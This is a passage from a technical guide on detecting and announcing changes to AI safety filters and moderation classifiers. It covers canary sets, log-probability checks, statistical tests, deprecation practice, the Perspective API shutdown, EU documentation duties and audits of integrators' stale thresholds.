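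It may seem odd that "x" can reveal anything about a model's behaviour elsewhere. It works because retraining typically changes all the weights, which slightly shifts the probabilities for unrelated text too. The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. On the researchers' benchmark of 290 altered models, it separated changed from unchanged models better than the alternatives. They also estimated the cost of hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices:

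| Method | Separation of changed from unchanged models (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities for "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Access is the main obstacle. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. A provider can also make the method more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

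The larger gap for safety is that the method can miss a change to a filter. No sensible filter blocks the letter "x", so if the provider changes a separate classifier but not the model, these log probabilities should stay the same while the app's refusals change. The method suits guard models better, because Llama Guard's safety score is the probability of its first token. If a host returns log probabilities, an integrator can track that score for every canary and notice a drop, say from 0.95 to 0.60, before any decision changes.

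| Method | Access needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Canary set | Ordinary requests | Any behaviour that the set doesn't cover |
| Model equality testing | Text outputs and an earlier or reference sample | Small changes, and filters that the prompts don't trigger |
| Rank test | Text outputs and a local copy of the model | The same filters; unusable for closed models |
| Log probabilities | An API that returns them | Separate filters, and changes that appear only later in an answer |

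A reasonable combination is to check log probabilities hourly, where available, and run a canary set daily. An alarm from the hourly check would be a reason to run the canary set immediately.

### Counting the decisions that changed

Suppose the homework app's canary set contains 500 harmful inputs. The number blocked falls from 475 to 450. The decisions on individual inputs are as follows:

| | Blocked now | Passes now |
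|---|---|---|
| Blocked before | 445 | 30 |
| Passed before | 5 | 20 |

*McNemar's test* uses only the 35 inputs whose decision changed. If the changes were random noise, each of those inputs would be equally likely to have moved in either direction. Let *b* be the number that newly pass and *c* the number newly blocked. The statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (30 − 5)² / 35 = 625 / 35 ≈ 17.9.

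By chance alone, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, and a split as uneven as 30 to 5 would occur about twice in 100,000 trials. The filter has almost certainly become more lenient on these inputs. Treating the two runs as separate samples of 500 gives a statistic of only about 9.0, because it ignores that both runs used the same inputs.

The test also applies roughly to Chen and colleagues' totals. GPT-4 went from answering 21 sensitive questions to 5, so between 16 and 26 decisions must have changed, depending on how many of the 5 were new. The statistic therefore lies between 9.8 and 16, and the change is convincing anywhere in that range. For GPT-3.5, which went from 2 to 8, the statistic lies between 3.6 and 6, so that change could plausibly be chance.

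Now suppose that 30 inputs newly pass and 28 are newly blocked. The total blocked falls only from 475 to 473. A dashboard that tracks this total would show almost no change, yet 58 decisions (11.6% of the set) have changed. McNemar's statistic is 2² / 58 ≈ 0.07, because the test detects a shift in one direction and here the changes almost cancel out.

To find out whether 58 is unusual, the team needs to know how many decisions change when the model doesn't. If two runs during the baseline period differed on 10 inputs, 58 is far too many to be noise. Chen and colleagues made this comparison for survey questions. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed, whereas two runs of the same version differed on 2.8% in March and 7.0% in June.

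The team should then look at which inputs changed. If the 30 that now pass are all about self-harm and the 28 newly blocked are all about fraud, the app has become worse at protecting vulnerable pupils, even though the number of blocked inputs has fallen by only two. Ma and colleagues recommend setting pass marks for groups of similar inputs, because single predictions change too often and overall accuracy can hide changes within a group.

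### How many inputs are enough

Suppose an update breaks the filter for 1% of harmful inputs. If the canaries are a random sample of such inputs, the chance that at least one of *n* canaries is affected is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. For a 95% chance,

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

so the team needs 299 inputs. Fifty would give it a chance of only 39%. A failure that affects 5% of inputs requires 59 canaries, and one that affects 0.1% requires 2,995.

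These numbers apply to each category separately. A set of 299 inputs spread across 13 categories has only 23 in each, so it has a 21% chance of catching a failure that affects 1% of one category. The calculation also assumes that an affected input fails every time. If affected inputs fail only half the time, a team that tries each input once needs 598 inputs.

The formula doesn't apply to handpicked examples, however many there are. Three hundred English insults wouldn't show that a filter had stopped working in Bengali. One new failure among 299 inputs could be noise, so it is only a reason to look more closely. The team can send that input another 20 times to see whether the failure repeats.

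### Random variation and false alarms

Some of the randomness in a model's answers is deliberate, because the provider's software picks each token by a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw varies. Even at a temperature of zero, answers to the same prompt can differ, because other users' requests in the same batch slightly affect the arithmetic and successive requests may run on different chips.

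One remedy is to send each canary five times and use the majority decision. Each input still counts as one result, because entering all 2,500 answers into McNemar's test as though they were independent would greatly overstate the team's certainty. The team should also keep the individual results, because a majority can hide a weakness. If the filter used to block an input every time and now blocks it in three runs out of five, the input still counts as blocked, but a pupil who tries it three times has about a 78% chance of getting it through at least once.

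Daily testing creates false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, one test a day produces about 18 false alarms a year, and separate daily tests for 13 categories produce about 237, enough that the team would soon stop reading them.

The simplest correction is to divide 5% by the number of tests. With one test a day, the threshold becomes about 0.014%, which the split of 30 to 5 easily meets. With 13 tests a day, it becomes about 0.001%, and the same split narrowly fails. Such a strict threshold would miss real problems, so it's better to follow an ordinary alarm with a second run and act only if that run also raises an alarm. Both runs should be compared with a baseline averaged over several days, because otherwise an unlucky baseline could cause both alarms.

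Chauvin and colleagues instead compared neighbouring 24-hour windows and reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This works well for sudden jumps but could miss a gradual decline, because each day would look much like the one before. The canary set therefore also needs a comparison with a fixed date. The researchers suggest trying CUSUM charts, which add up small deviations until the total passes a threshold.

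### Keeping the canaries private

A canary set becomes less useful if the provider trains on it. The model may learn to refuse those 500 messages and still answer similar ones, so the results would stay good, or even improve, as the protection got worse. This could happen unintentionally, for example if the team published the set or the provider trained on customers' requests. A provider could also recognise monitoring requests and give them consistent answers. Chauvin and colleagues consider this possible but think that being caught would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

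To check for leakage, the team can write 600 inputs in the same way, randomly assign 300 to daily use, and send the other 300 only once every few months. If the filter blocks 97% of the daily inputs but only 88% of the others, the daily results are probably too optimistic. Replacing a few canaries each month also helps, as long as the old and new ones run side by side for a while so that the replacement doesn't look like a change in the model.

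Hundreds of harmful messages a day may also look like abuse. OpenAI can suspend a whole organisation over one user's requests, so the tests should carry their own `safety_identifier`, and the team should read the provider's rules on safety testing before it starts.

### Working out what changed

Combining the methods can narrow down the cause:

| What the team sees | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
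| Canary decisions change, but log probabilities for "x" don't | A separate safety filter |
| Both change | New weights, hidden instructions or serving software |
| Log probabilities change, but canary decisions don't | The same, with no effect so far on the behaviour tested |
| Canary decisions change on two snapshots on the same day | Something the snapshots share, such as a filter |

The last row depends on running the canaries on an older snapshot as well. The team should also check the model name in the responses, in case the provider has sent the requests to a different model. It should also rerun some stored answers through its own judge, in case the judge has changed instead.

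The provider may not confirm a suspected change. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about changes they suspected, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The homework app's team may therefore have to adjust its own filters and prompts without learning what the provider did.

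## Releasing a change of meaning and retiring the old version

A provider knows what it changed and can measure the effect before release, so it can save its integrators most of this investigation. First it has to recognise which changes they need to be told about.

### A test for breaking changes

A change of meaning is *breaking* if a reasonable integrator's decision would differ on the same input. Let *f*<sub>old</sub>(*x*) and *f*<sub>new</sub>(*x*) be the tool's outputs for input *x* before and after the update, and let *d* be the integrator's decision rule, such as "block at 0.7 or above". The update breaks that rule if *d*(*f*<sub>new</sub>(*x*)) differs from *d*(*f*<sub>old</sub>(*x*)) for more than a handful of inputs. Relying on accidental details, such as the third decimal place of a score, is not reasonable, but relying on a threshold chosen by trying out messages is, because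 providers tell integrators to set their own thresholds.

In an invented example, a provider retrains the classifier behind its `harassment` score. The old version counted insults aimed at politicians, and the new one counts only attacks on private people. The provider runs both versions on 20,000 stored comments, at three thresholds its customers might use:

| Threshold | Old flags | New flags | Newly flagged | Newly passed | Old flags lost |
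|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 640 | 520 | 60 | 180 | 28% |
| 0.7 | 400 | 250 | 20 | 170 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 150 | 60 | 5 | 95 | 63% |

At 0.7, the decision changes for only 190 comments, but customers would lose 43% of their flags. The provider should compare the changed decisions with the number of flags, because an announcement that 99% of decisions stay the same would be true but would not show this loss.

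Retraining shifts nearly every score a little, and the new model still passes the test if few comments cross a threshold. The provider can't know every customer's threshold, but it can try several and repeat the comparison for each language.

### New categories and new defaults

A new category seems harmless because it only adds information. That is true if the existing categories keep their contents, which they often don't. In February 2024, AWS (2024), Amazon's cloud business, added 26 labels to the image moderation model in Rekognition, its service for analysing images and video, and went from two levels of labels to three. The mapping in AWS's *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response* shows what this did to rules written for version 6.1:

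| Old rule | Effect under version 7 |
|---|---|
| Block the top-level category "Suggestive" | The category is gone, and its contents are split between swimwear and a category for partial nudity and kissing |
| Block "Drugs" but allow "Tobacco" | One top-level category now covers both |
| Block "Violence" but allow "Visually Disturbing" | Explosions have moved from the second category to the first, so the rule blocks them |
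| Block any label named "Explicit Nudity" | The name still exists, one level down, but no longer covers sexual activity or sex toys |

The last rule is the most dangerous because it still matches something. An image that gets only the label for sexual activity would pass.

Cloudinary offers Rekognition's moderation through its own image service, and its documentation lists the label names from version 6.1, including `suggestive` and `drugs`. Its customers need to find out whether Cloudinary translates the new labels back into the old ones.

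New categories can also affect customers who never look at categories. If a tool sets `flagged` to true whenever any category is true, each added category produces extra flags. The provider can avoid this by leaving the new category out of `flagged` until a customer opts in.

A new default, such as Google's switch to having Gemini's filters off, fails the test for every integrator who omitted the setting, if it changes any results. Integrators who set the value explicitly aren't affected. The provider can use its request logs to find the customers who omitted the setting and write to them. It can also tie the new default to a new API version, so that old code keeps the old behaviour.

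Anthropic did something similar when it withdrew `temperature` and two related settings. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, API version 2026-10-21 rejects any request that includes them. Earlier versions reject them only on newer models and only when the value isn't the default. For a safety setting, too, an error is better than silently ignoring a value the customer chose.

### Alias or snapshot

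Automatic updates through an alias get a fix to every customer on the same day, including those who never read the provider's emails. With snapshots, a published trick for evading the filter keeps working against customers who haven't migrated, and Kim's figures on late migrations suggest there could be many of them. But a snapshot keeps thresholds and tests valid, and lets the integrator choose a quiet week to migrate.

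Whether the old or the new version is safer depends on how quickly the integrator acts and whether the update shifts the scores. Suppose a newly discovered weakness lets an extra 20 harmful messages a week past a forum's old filter. The new model fixes this but gives every message a lower score, so at the forum's existing threshold it misses an extra 60 a week.

| Arrangement | Extra misses per week | Weeks | Total |
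|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot; the forum tests and migrates in a month | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Alias; the forum notices and resets its threshold | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Snapshot; the forum migrates late | 20 | 12 | 240 |
| Snapshot; the forum does nothing for a year | 20 | 52 | 1,040 |
| Alias; the forum does nothing for a year | 60 | 52 | 3,120 |

The inattentive forum does worst with the alias, even though automatic updates are meant to protect customers like it. If the provider had rescaled the new scores so that the old threshold still worked, the forum would have received the fix without having to do anything. An alias should therefore deliver only updates that pass the breaking-change test, and a breaking update should get a new name.

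There are several compromises for breaking updates:

- **Parallel running.** For a few months, each response contains the old score and, in a separate field, the new one. The integrator can then choose a new threshold from its own traffic. The provider pays to run two models.
- **Forced expiry.** The old version ends on a date that everybody knows. Microsoft sets the retirement date of a generally available model when it launches, 18 months ahead, and restricts the model to existing customers after 12 months.
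- **Automatic migration with an extension.** AWS kept existing Rekognition video customers on version 6.1 until 13 May 2024 and gave them a private software kit for testing version 7. Customers who asked by 30 April could stay until 10 June, and AWS moved the rest automatically.
- **Urgent fixes for everyone.** A provider that has to close a serious hole at once can still keep the change narrow, for example by blocking one new disguise for threats without retraining the whole classifier, and announce it the same day.

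AWS's approach to Rekognition was one of the better ones because it gave customers a table mapping old labels to new ones as well as a date. But customers had to work out for themselves how the confidence scores had changed.

### How much notice providers give

These are the notice periods for the main providers' language models:

| Provider | Stated minimum | Recent case | After retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
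| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 for specialised variants, perhaps 2 weeks for previews | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: 3 months | The model stops accepting requests |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days | A 404 ("not found") error |
| Google, Gemini API | 2 weeks for previews | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 29 days | An error or an answer from another model |

OpenAI allows itself to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. It gave notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 October 2026 and will shut them down on 14 January 2027. That looks like half the promised period, and OpenAI doesn't explain why in its list of retirements. Someone on its developer forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice".

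OpenAI gave six months' notice before shutting down its older moderation models. Its *Deprecations* page dates the notice to 28 April 2025 and the shutdown to 27 October. The entry lists `omni-moderation` as the replacement but includes no warning that the new model's scores mean something different.

A recommended replacement can change before the old model shuts down. In August 2026, OpenAI recommended `gpt-5.6-sol` to users of GPT-5, which shuts down on 11 December. It now recommends `gpt-6.1-sol`, so a team that tested the replacement early tested a model OpenAI no longer recommends.

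An older version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice, subject to a footnote, and Claude Opus 3 got slightly more than that in 2025. Every retirement Anthropic has announced since February 2026 came with about 60 days' notice. Anthropic also sets an earliest retirement date for each new model, usually a year after launch. Those dates don't apply on Amazon Bedrock or on the version of Claude that Google manages, so the same model name can stop working on different days on different platforms.

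Google's practice is harder to predict. On Google's developer forum, Vu_Thanh_Tung, in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, asked whether requests to a retired model would fail or go to a newer one. According to the reply, they fail with a 404 error unless the developer uses a `latest` alias, and Google announces the retirement of preview models at least two weeks ahead. Google also describes 404 errors as typical on its cloud service. But Google's changelog for the Gemini API shows that in 2026 it gave only 11 days' notice for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, then pointed the old name to the next version.

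Google redirected these stable models soon after release or with little warning. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and redirected the name eight weeks later, with no earlier warning in the changelog. In September, Google wrote that the Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated". According to Releasebot, Google deprecated 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash on 2 November, about four weeks before it redirected them.

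A redirect to the new model is often better than an error for a chat application, but it is usually worse for a tool whose scores feed a threshold, because the integrator keeps receiving numbers on an unfamiliar scale. An error at least reaches the application's failure handling, though an application that fails open will then let everything through. A provider that redirects should return the new model's name in every response and say what the customer can still rely on. Google gave that assurance in November when it redirected the preview version of an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for searching. It explained that the new version used the same embedding space, so developers didn't need to reprocess their stored data.

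### Two kinds of version number

Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails filters what goes into and comes out of language models. According to AWS's *Deploy your guardrail*, a customer edits a working draft and then saves a numbered version, which is a snapshot of the guardrail. AWS's *GuardrailConfiguration* requires a version number or the word `DRAFT`, so a developer can't leave the version out by accident. Choosing `DRAFT` in production amounts to using an alias that colleagues can change.

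The version number of an AWS guardrail identifies the customer's settings. AWS's *CreateGuardrailVersion* describes a version as a snapshot of a configuration. That description doesn't guarantee that Amazon's classifiers behind those settings will stay fixed, so version 3 with a filter set to "high" might block different messages next year.

AWS Rekognition returns a field called `ModerationModelVersion` with its results, which gives the version of the base model that looked for unsafe content. An integrator who logs this field can find the exact day the model changed. The field doesn't identify the rules the integrator applied to the labels, so a good log also needs a version number for those rules.

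### Headers and brownouts

HTTP, the protocol that carries web requests, has two standard headers for announcing a retirement. `Sunset`, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 8594 in 2019, gives the date when a resource will probably stop responding. `Deprecation`, from RFC 9745 in 2025, gives the date from which the provider considers it deprecated. If OpenAI sent these headers with answers from GPT-4o, they might read:

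- `Deprecation: @1791936000`
- `Sunset: Thu, 14 Jan 2027 00:00:00 GMT`

The first value is 14 October 2026, written as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. A client library could read the headers and log a warning, which would reach developers who ignore email. OpenAI offers similar information as a `shutdown_date` field in its list of models, but a program has to request that list to see it.

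The headers suit AI services imperfectly. They describe a web address, but providers serve many models from one address and read the model's name from the request body. A `Sunset` header from a moderation endpoint wouldn't show whether the whole endpoint or only one model was closing, unless the provider explained this elsewhere. And when a provider points an alias to a new model, it isn't retiring anything, so neither header applies.

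A *planned brownout* is a short, announced outage of the old version before its final shutdown. Forgotten integrations fail during the brownout, while the provider can still switch the old version back on. GitHub used brownouts in 2020 before it stopped accepting passwords for its API.

With a safety tool, a brownout can let harmful content through. A forum that receives 10,000 messages a week, 2% of them harmful, would let through about one harmful message during a one-hour brownout if it fails open. That is acceptable if it reveals the problem. But Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective API handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, so an hour without it would have left about 21 million unscored. A provider of that size should start with a few minutes, during working hours, and return a distinct error code so that integrators don't mistake the brownout for a random failure.

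`Deprecation` and `Sunset` give dates, and a brownout shows only that an application depends on the old version, so developers can't learn from these signals how the meaning has changed. A hurried developer can stop the errors by pasting in the new model's name while leaving the old threshold in place.

### The closure of Perspective API

Jigsaw is giving Perspective's users plenty of time before it shuts the service down, but no direct migration support. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw stopped handling requests for access and for higher quotas in February 2026 and will keep the service running until 31 December. It attributes the shutdown to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool.

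Hartmann and colleagues set out to measure how much research depended on Perspective. They found 241 papers that used or studied it:

- 83 tested it as a baseline against other classifiers
- 61 used it to evaluate language models
- 50 used it to measure online discussion in social science
- 29 used it to filter training data
- 18 criticised the tool itself

The first author sorted the papers by hand, and a language model given the same extracts assigned the same type of use in 80% of cases. The true number of papers is probably higher, since the researchers found 12 of the 241 only by following citations from datasets.

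Some developers filtered training text with Perspective and then used it to grade the resulting models, so its errors in filtering recurred in the grading. A silent change to a tool used this way affects both the model and its evaluation.

Between May and August 2026, the researchers scored 77 public datasets with Perspective and published the results for 5.9 million pieces of text. The archive contains record identifiers and scores but not the text itself, which is available from the original datasets. Because Perspective doesn't report its model version, each record includes the time of the request instead. After the shutdown, people can use the archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same text, but it has no scores for comments that nobody submitted in time.

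Hartmann and colleagues also propose ten requirements for a successor:

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A fixed, citable version behind every result |
| Validity | A statement of what the tool measures and where that stops applying |
| Contextuality | Input on who is speaking, to whom, and what came before |
| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far people agree |
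| Multilinguality | Separate results for each language |
| Independence | Open-source software that no vendor controls, separate from what it evaluates |
| Transparency | Open weights, training data and labelling instructions |
| Legitimacy | A definition of toxicity worked out with the communities affected |
| Accountability | Continuous outside audits with published fixes |
| Sustainability | Funding that survives the loss of any one funder |

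A commercial provider won't meet all ten, and some would be expensive for anyone, though the researchers give no cost estimate. But any provider could meet the first two, which would have prevented much of the confusion over Perspective's scores. The researchers conclude that no available classifier meets both. They are slightly unfair to OpenAI, because they describe its endpoint as a single alias when OpenAI also lists a dated snapshot. Their second criticism still holds, because the definitions of OpenAI's scores have shifted over the years.

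Their most practical suggestion is that a provider can hand a tool over instead of closing it. Meta transferred Dynabench, a benchmarking platform, to MLCommons in 2022. They ask Jigsaw to release at least the model versions for each language and the labelling guidelines, so that researchers could work out what the old scores meant even if nobody ran the service again.

### "Reuse your existing thresholds"

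Other companies now compete for Perspective's customers. Moderation API's *Perspective API ends Dec 31* advises developers to reuse their existing thresholds because "both APIs return 0 to 1 scores". The company's FAQ adds "with minor tuning". The company also recommends comparing the two tools on old messages and offers free help with this. The comparison is sound advice, but the shared range doesn't justify keeping the thresholds, because it doesn't make the two scores equivalent.

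For a forum where 2% of comments are toxic, a Perspective score of 0.7 would, by the earlier calculation, correspond to about 0.045 on a replacement perfectly calibrated for that forum. A score of 0.7 on the replacement would correspond to about 0.99 on Perspective. If the forum kept its blocking threshold at 0.7, it would stop blocking almost everything it used to block, even though both tools ranked the comments in the same order.

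Other differences would remain even if the two scales matched:

- Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, which its documentation didn't mention. A replacement that reads the whole comment will catch abuse in the final paragraph of a long one.
- Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. If the replacement treats the languages more evenly, a single threshold will have very different effects on Hindi and English speakers.
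- Moderation API can take earlier messages into account, so the same sentence may get different scores in different threads.

The Perspective half of the company's sample code reads the toxicity score. The replacement half avoids the threshold problem by checking only whether `flagged` is true, so a developer who copied it would replace the forum's own cut-off with the vendor's.

A replacement tool can keep the old format and still change what a score means. ExtraLenses' *The self-hosted Perspective API replacement* advertises the same request and response format as Perspective and "No code changes to your moderation logic", but the product tags individual sentences instead of whole comments. If an application blocks a comment whenever one sentence crosses the threshold, and each harmless sentence has an independent 1% chance of crossing it, a harmless ten-sentence comment has a 9.6% chance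 of being blocked.

While Perspective is still running, a forum can score 10,000 recent messages in less than three hours at the default limit of one request a second. If it saves those scores, it can run any replacement on the same messages in January and choose a threshold that matches its old flag rate.

### What EU law requires

Article 53(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to write documentation for companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. Providers must keep the documentation up to date and make it available to those companies. It must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and include at least the items in Annex XII. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

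Annex XII lists the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, release date, architecture, licence, input and output formats, the technical means of integrating it, and information about its training data, along with a few similar items. It doesn't mention score distributions, thresholds, refusal rates or differences from the previous version. On a plain reading, the duty applies to changes like this:

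| What changes | Does the duty cover it? |
|---|---|
| The acceptable use policy | Yes, Annex XII names it |
| The format of the output | Yes, Annex XII names it |
| What the model itself refuses | Probably, as a capability or limitation |
| A separate filter around the model | Unclear: Annex XII doesn't mention filters, but one that blocks a whole subject limits what integrators can do with the model |
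| A standalone moderation classifier | Probably not, because it does one narrow job |

The law therefore covers changes to an interface more clearly than changes to what its outputs mean. A provider that renamed a field would have to update its documentation, but it might not have to if it retrained a moderation classifier and the classifier then flagged half as much content.

Providers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories commit to updating their documentation when relevant information changes, including for new versions of the same model, and to keeping old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release. They also agree to answer integrators' requests for further information they need, normally within 14 days, so an integrator who suspects that a filter has changed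 has a reason to ask in writing. But neither Article 53 of the Act nor the code's transparency chapter requires a provider to warn integrators before a change or to measure its effect, so an integrator who needs either should put it in the contract.

### A model change notice

A provider can put what integrators need on one page. Here is a notice for the retrained `harassment` classifier from the start of this section, with invented details:

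| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| What is changing | The `harassment` score moves from version 4 to version 5. The field name and the range from 0 to 1 stay the same. |
| Old meaning | Confidence that the comment insults or threatens anyone, including public figures |
| New meaning | Confidence that the comment insults or threatens a private person. Insults aimed at politicians no longer count; threats against them appear under `threat`. |
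| Affected decisions | Blocking, review queues and account suspensions based on `harassment`; charts that compare months before and after the change |
| Unaffected decisions | Anything based only on other categories. `flagged` will keep using version 4 until 1 September 2027. |
| Measured differences | On 20,000 English comments at a threshold of 0.7, flags fall from 400 to 250, with 170 comments newly passed and 20 newly flagged. Results for other languages are attached. |
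| Starting threshold | 0.58 on version 5 gives about as many flags as 0.7 on version 4. Check this on your own messages. |
| Dates | Both scores appear in every response from 1 March 2027. Version 4 ends on 1 September 2027, and requests for it will then return the error `version_retired`. |

The test cases come with it:

| Comment | Version 4 | Version 5 | Decision at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The minister is a lying coward" | 0.84 | 0.22 | Blocked before, passes now |
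| "Nobody in this group would miss you" | 0.41 | 0.76 | Passed before, blocked now |
| "You're a lying coward, Dave" | 0.81 | 0.88 | Blocked by both |
| "The referee was hopeless" | 0.35 | 0.12 | Passes both |

An integrator can send the first two comments to find out which version is running, and the last two to check that ordinary behaviour is unchanged. No threshold can settle the policy question the first comment raises, which is whether to block insults against ministers. A newspaper that wants to block them will need another rule, because lowering the threshold to 0.22 would also block many harmless comments.

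Providers may worry that examples like these help people evade the filter, which is a good reason to withhold the details of an urgent security fix until most customers have it. But hiding a change of definition gives little protection, since anyone can find the new boundary by posting a few comments. A more serious risk is that customers will stop reading notices if they get too many. A provider should therefore send one only when an update fails the breaking-change test, and list smaller updates in a changelog.

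Providers can give part of the notice through software. In lm-evaluation-harness, a tool for evaluating language models, each test has a version number. Contributors raise it with every breaking change and record the date and a description. A moderation provider could do the same for each category and let an application declare the version it was tested with. If the application declares `harassment` version 4 and the server returns version 5, the client library can raise an alert before anyone applies the old threshold to the new score.

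## Auditing integrators for stale safety assumptions

A change notice is useful only if the integrator knows which of its rules, settings and charts depend on what changed. After two or three years of edits by different people, often nobody knows. An audit finds these dependencies and checks whether the assumptions behind them still hold.

Take an invented broadband company whose support chatbot has been running since early 2024. It now answers customers with `gemini-3.8-flash` and can look up their accounts. Three checks surround the model:

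- The company's own code sends each customer message to OpenAI's moderation endpoint and ends the chat if the harassment score reaches 0.8.
- LangChain, an open-source framework for building applications on language models, sends the chatbot's answers to the same endpoint.
- A filter package that another team maintains checks the answers with Llama Guard, because OpenAI's endpoint has no privacy category.

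### The steps in order

1. List every safety dependency, including those inside wrappers.
2. Write each assumption as a sentence that a test could prove false, with its source and date.
3. Search code and configuration for fixed thresholds, category codes, aliases and omitted settings.
4. Compare each assumption with the provider's current documentation.
5. Test the whole path, from the customer's message to what the chatbot does.
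6. Rank the failures by harm and exposure.
7. Give each assumption an owner and a review date.

The list comes before the search because a search covers only the code somebody thought to include. The chatbot's own repository, for example, doesn't mention Llama Guard. The quickest way to find such dependencies is to send one message through the live system and record every outside service it contacts.

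Wrappers need a closer look because one line of code can bring in several default settings. LangChain's moderation component uses the alias `omni-moderation-latest` unless the developer names another model. By default, it checks customers' messages and the model's answers, but not the results of tool calls. The broadband company turned off moderation of messages, which its own code already checks, and kept the other defaults. So if a tool call returns account notes that contain an abusive email, the text reaches Gemini unmoderated, although nobody at the company decided that it should.

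Firewall rules, dashboard queries, contracts, risk assessments and the handbook for human agents can also depend on what a label means, even though they aren't part of the code.

### The assumption register

An *assumption register* is a table of the assumptions about safety tools that a system depends on. Each entry must be testable, so it names an input and what should happen to it. "We use Gemini's safety filters" doesn't belong in the table because no test result could contradict it.

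| Assumption | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|
| **Label:** If an answer reveals another customer's personal data, Llama Guard returns S6 and the chatbot withholds the answer. | Filter team's notes on Llama Guard 2 | May 2024 |
| **Threshold:** Ending chats at a harassment score of 0.8 stops at least 75% of abusive messages and at most 1% of ordinary complaints. | Company's test on 300 messages | February 2024 |
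| **Default:** If a request contains no safety settings, Gemini blocks content with a medium or high probability of harm. | A guide on another company's website | Unknown |
| **Refusal count:** Every answer that starts "I'm sorry, but I can't" is a refusal by the model. | Description on the dashboard | June 2025 |

The source and date of each entry suggest where to look first. Two of these entries are older than the models now in use, and one has no date. The team should write the entries before reading the current documentation, because otherwise they may record what they just learned instead of what the code relies on.

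### What to search for

| Look for | Examples | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | `0.8`, `category_scores`, `BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH` | Which model version did somebody choose this for? |
| Category codes | `S` followed by one or two digits | Which version's list does the code use? |
| Aliases | `latest`, model names without a date | Can the provider move this name? |
| Omitted settings | Model calls without `safety_settings` | What does the provider do by default? |
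| Refusals and blocks | "can't help", `SAFETY`, `content_filter` | Which component produces this signal? |

A text search for a setting misses calls that omit it, so the team also lists every call to the model and crosses off those that contain the setting.

Auditors should compare the assumptions with the current documentation for the exact model and interface in use. For the chatbot, the third assumption conflicts with Google's current page, which lists the filters as off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later.

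### Where stale assumptions come from

The developer who wrote the third assumption may have read the documentation carefully but relied on a page that is wrong for current models. TheNeuralBase's *Safety block*, a lesson on the Gemini API, advises people building a consumer chatbot without special requirements to keep the default settings, which it gives as `BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE`. On a current model, the default settings leave the adjustable filters off.

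The guide on Mintlify's site also gives the old default. It recommends recording which safety settings an application uses and why, which is good advice, but a developer who relied on the guide would record the wrong default. Coding assistants may well read the guide too.

Old copies of official pages cause the same problem. An earlier version of Google's Firebase guide, *Understand and use safety settings*, is still online at a second address and gives medium and above as the default. The current guide names no default, so a developer who found both pages could reasonably think the old default still applied.

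Wrappers can also preserve old definitions. LangChain's older tutorial *Moderation chain* shows a model repeating "you are stupid" and the wrapper replacing it with a notice that the text "violates OpenAI's content policy". LiteLLM's *OpenAI Moderation*, a page about a gateway to many models, also describes flagged content as violating OpenAI's moderation policy. OpenAI now calls such content potentially harmful, but a developer who has read only the wrapper's documentation wouldn't know that.

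Coding assistants are another source, because they learn from old code. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, gave seven language models 28,125 unfinished Python functions. They looked at completions that called either a deprecated function or its replacement, and found that 25% to 38% used the deprecated one. The surrounding code made a large difference:

| Surrounding code | Share of these completions that used the deprecated function |
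|---|---|
| Outdated | 70% to 90% |
| Up to date | 9% to 18% |

If the broadband company asks an assistant to add a feature next to code that blocks at 0.8, the new code will probably block at 0.8 too, so it is worth correcting old examples first.

Giving the assistant the right information reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 270 library updates in *When LLMs Lag Behind*. When the prompt included only a description of the update, the models at least partly adopted the change about 75% of the time, but on average only 43% of the code examples ran. With the full documentation, 66% ran.

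A successful run doesn't rule out stale assumptions either, because deprecated functions may still work. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) examined tasks in which both a current function and a deprecated one worked. A method called Memory got 74% of tasks right if deprecated functions counted as correct, but only 45% if they didn't.

Most models in the first two of these studies are old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, and current assistants probably do better. But the studies covered functions with new names or parameters, not safety settings. Wang and colleagues found that models had more trouble when old and new usage looked alike, as when PyTorch moved functions to another package and changed nothing else. A changed default is an extreme case, because the old and new code are identical. An assistant can notice the change only if it checks the current documentation for a setting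 that isn't in the code.

### Choosing inputs that reveal the change

A test should send a real input through the whole system and check what the customer would see. The input should target whatever changed. For the broadband company's filter, the input should be an answer that reveals personal data, because privacy is one of the categories that moved.

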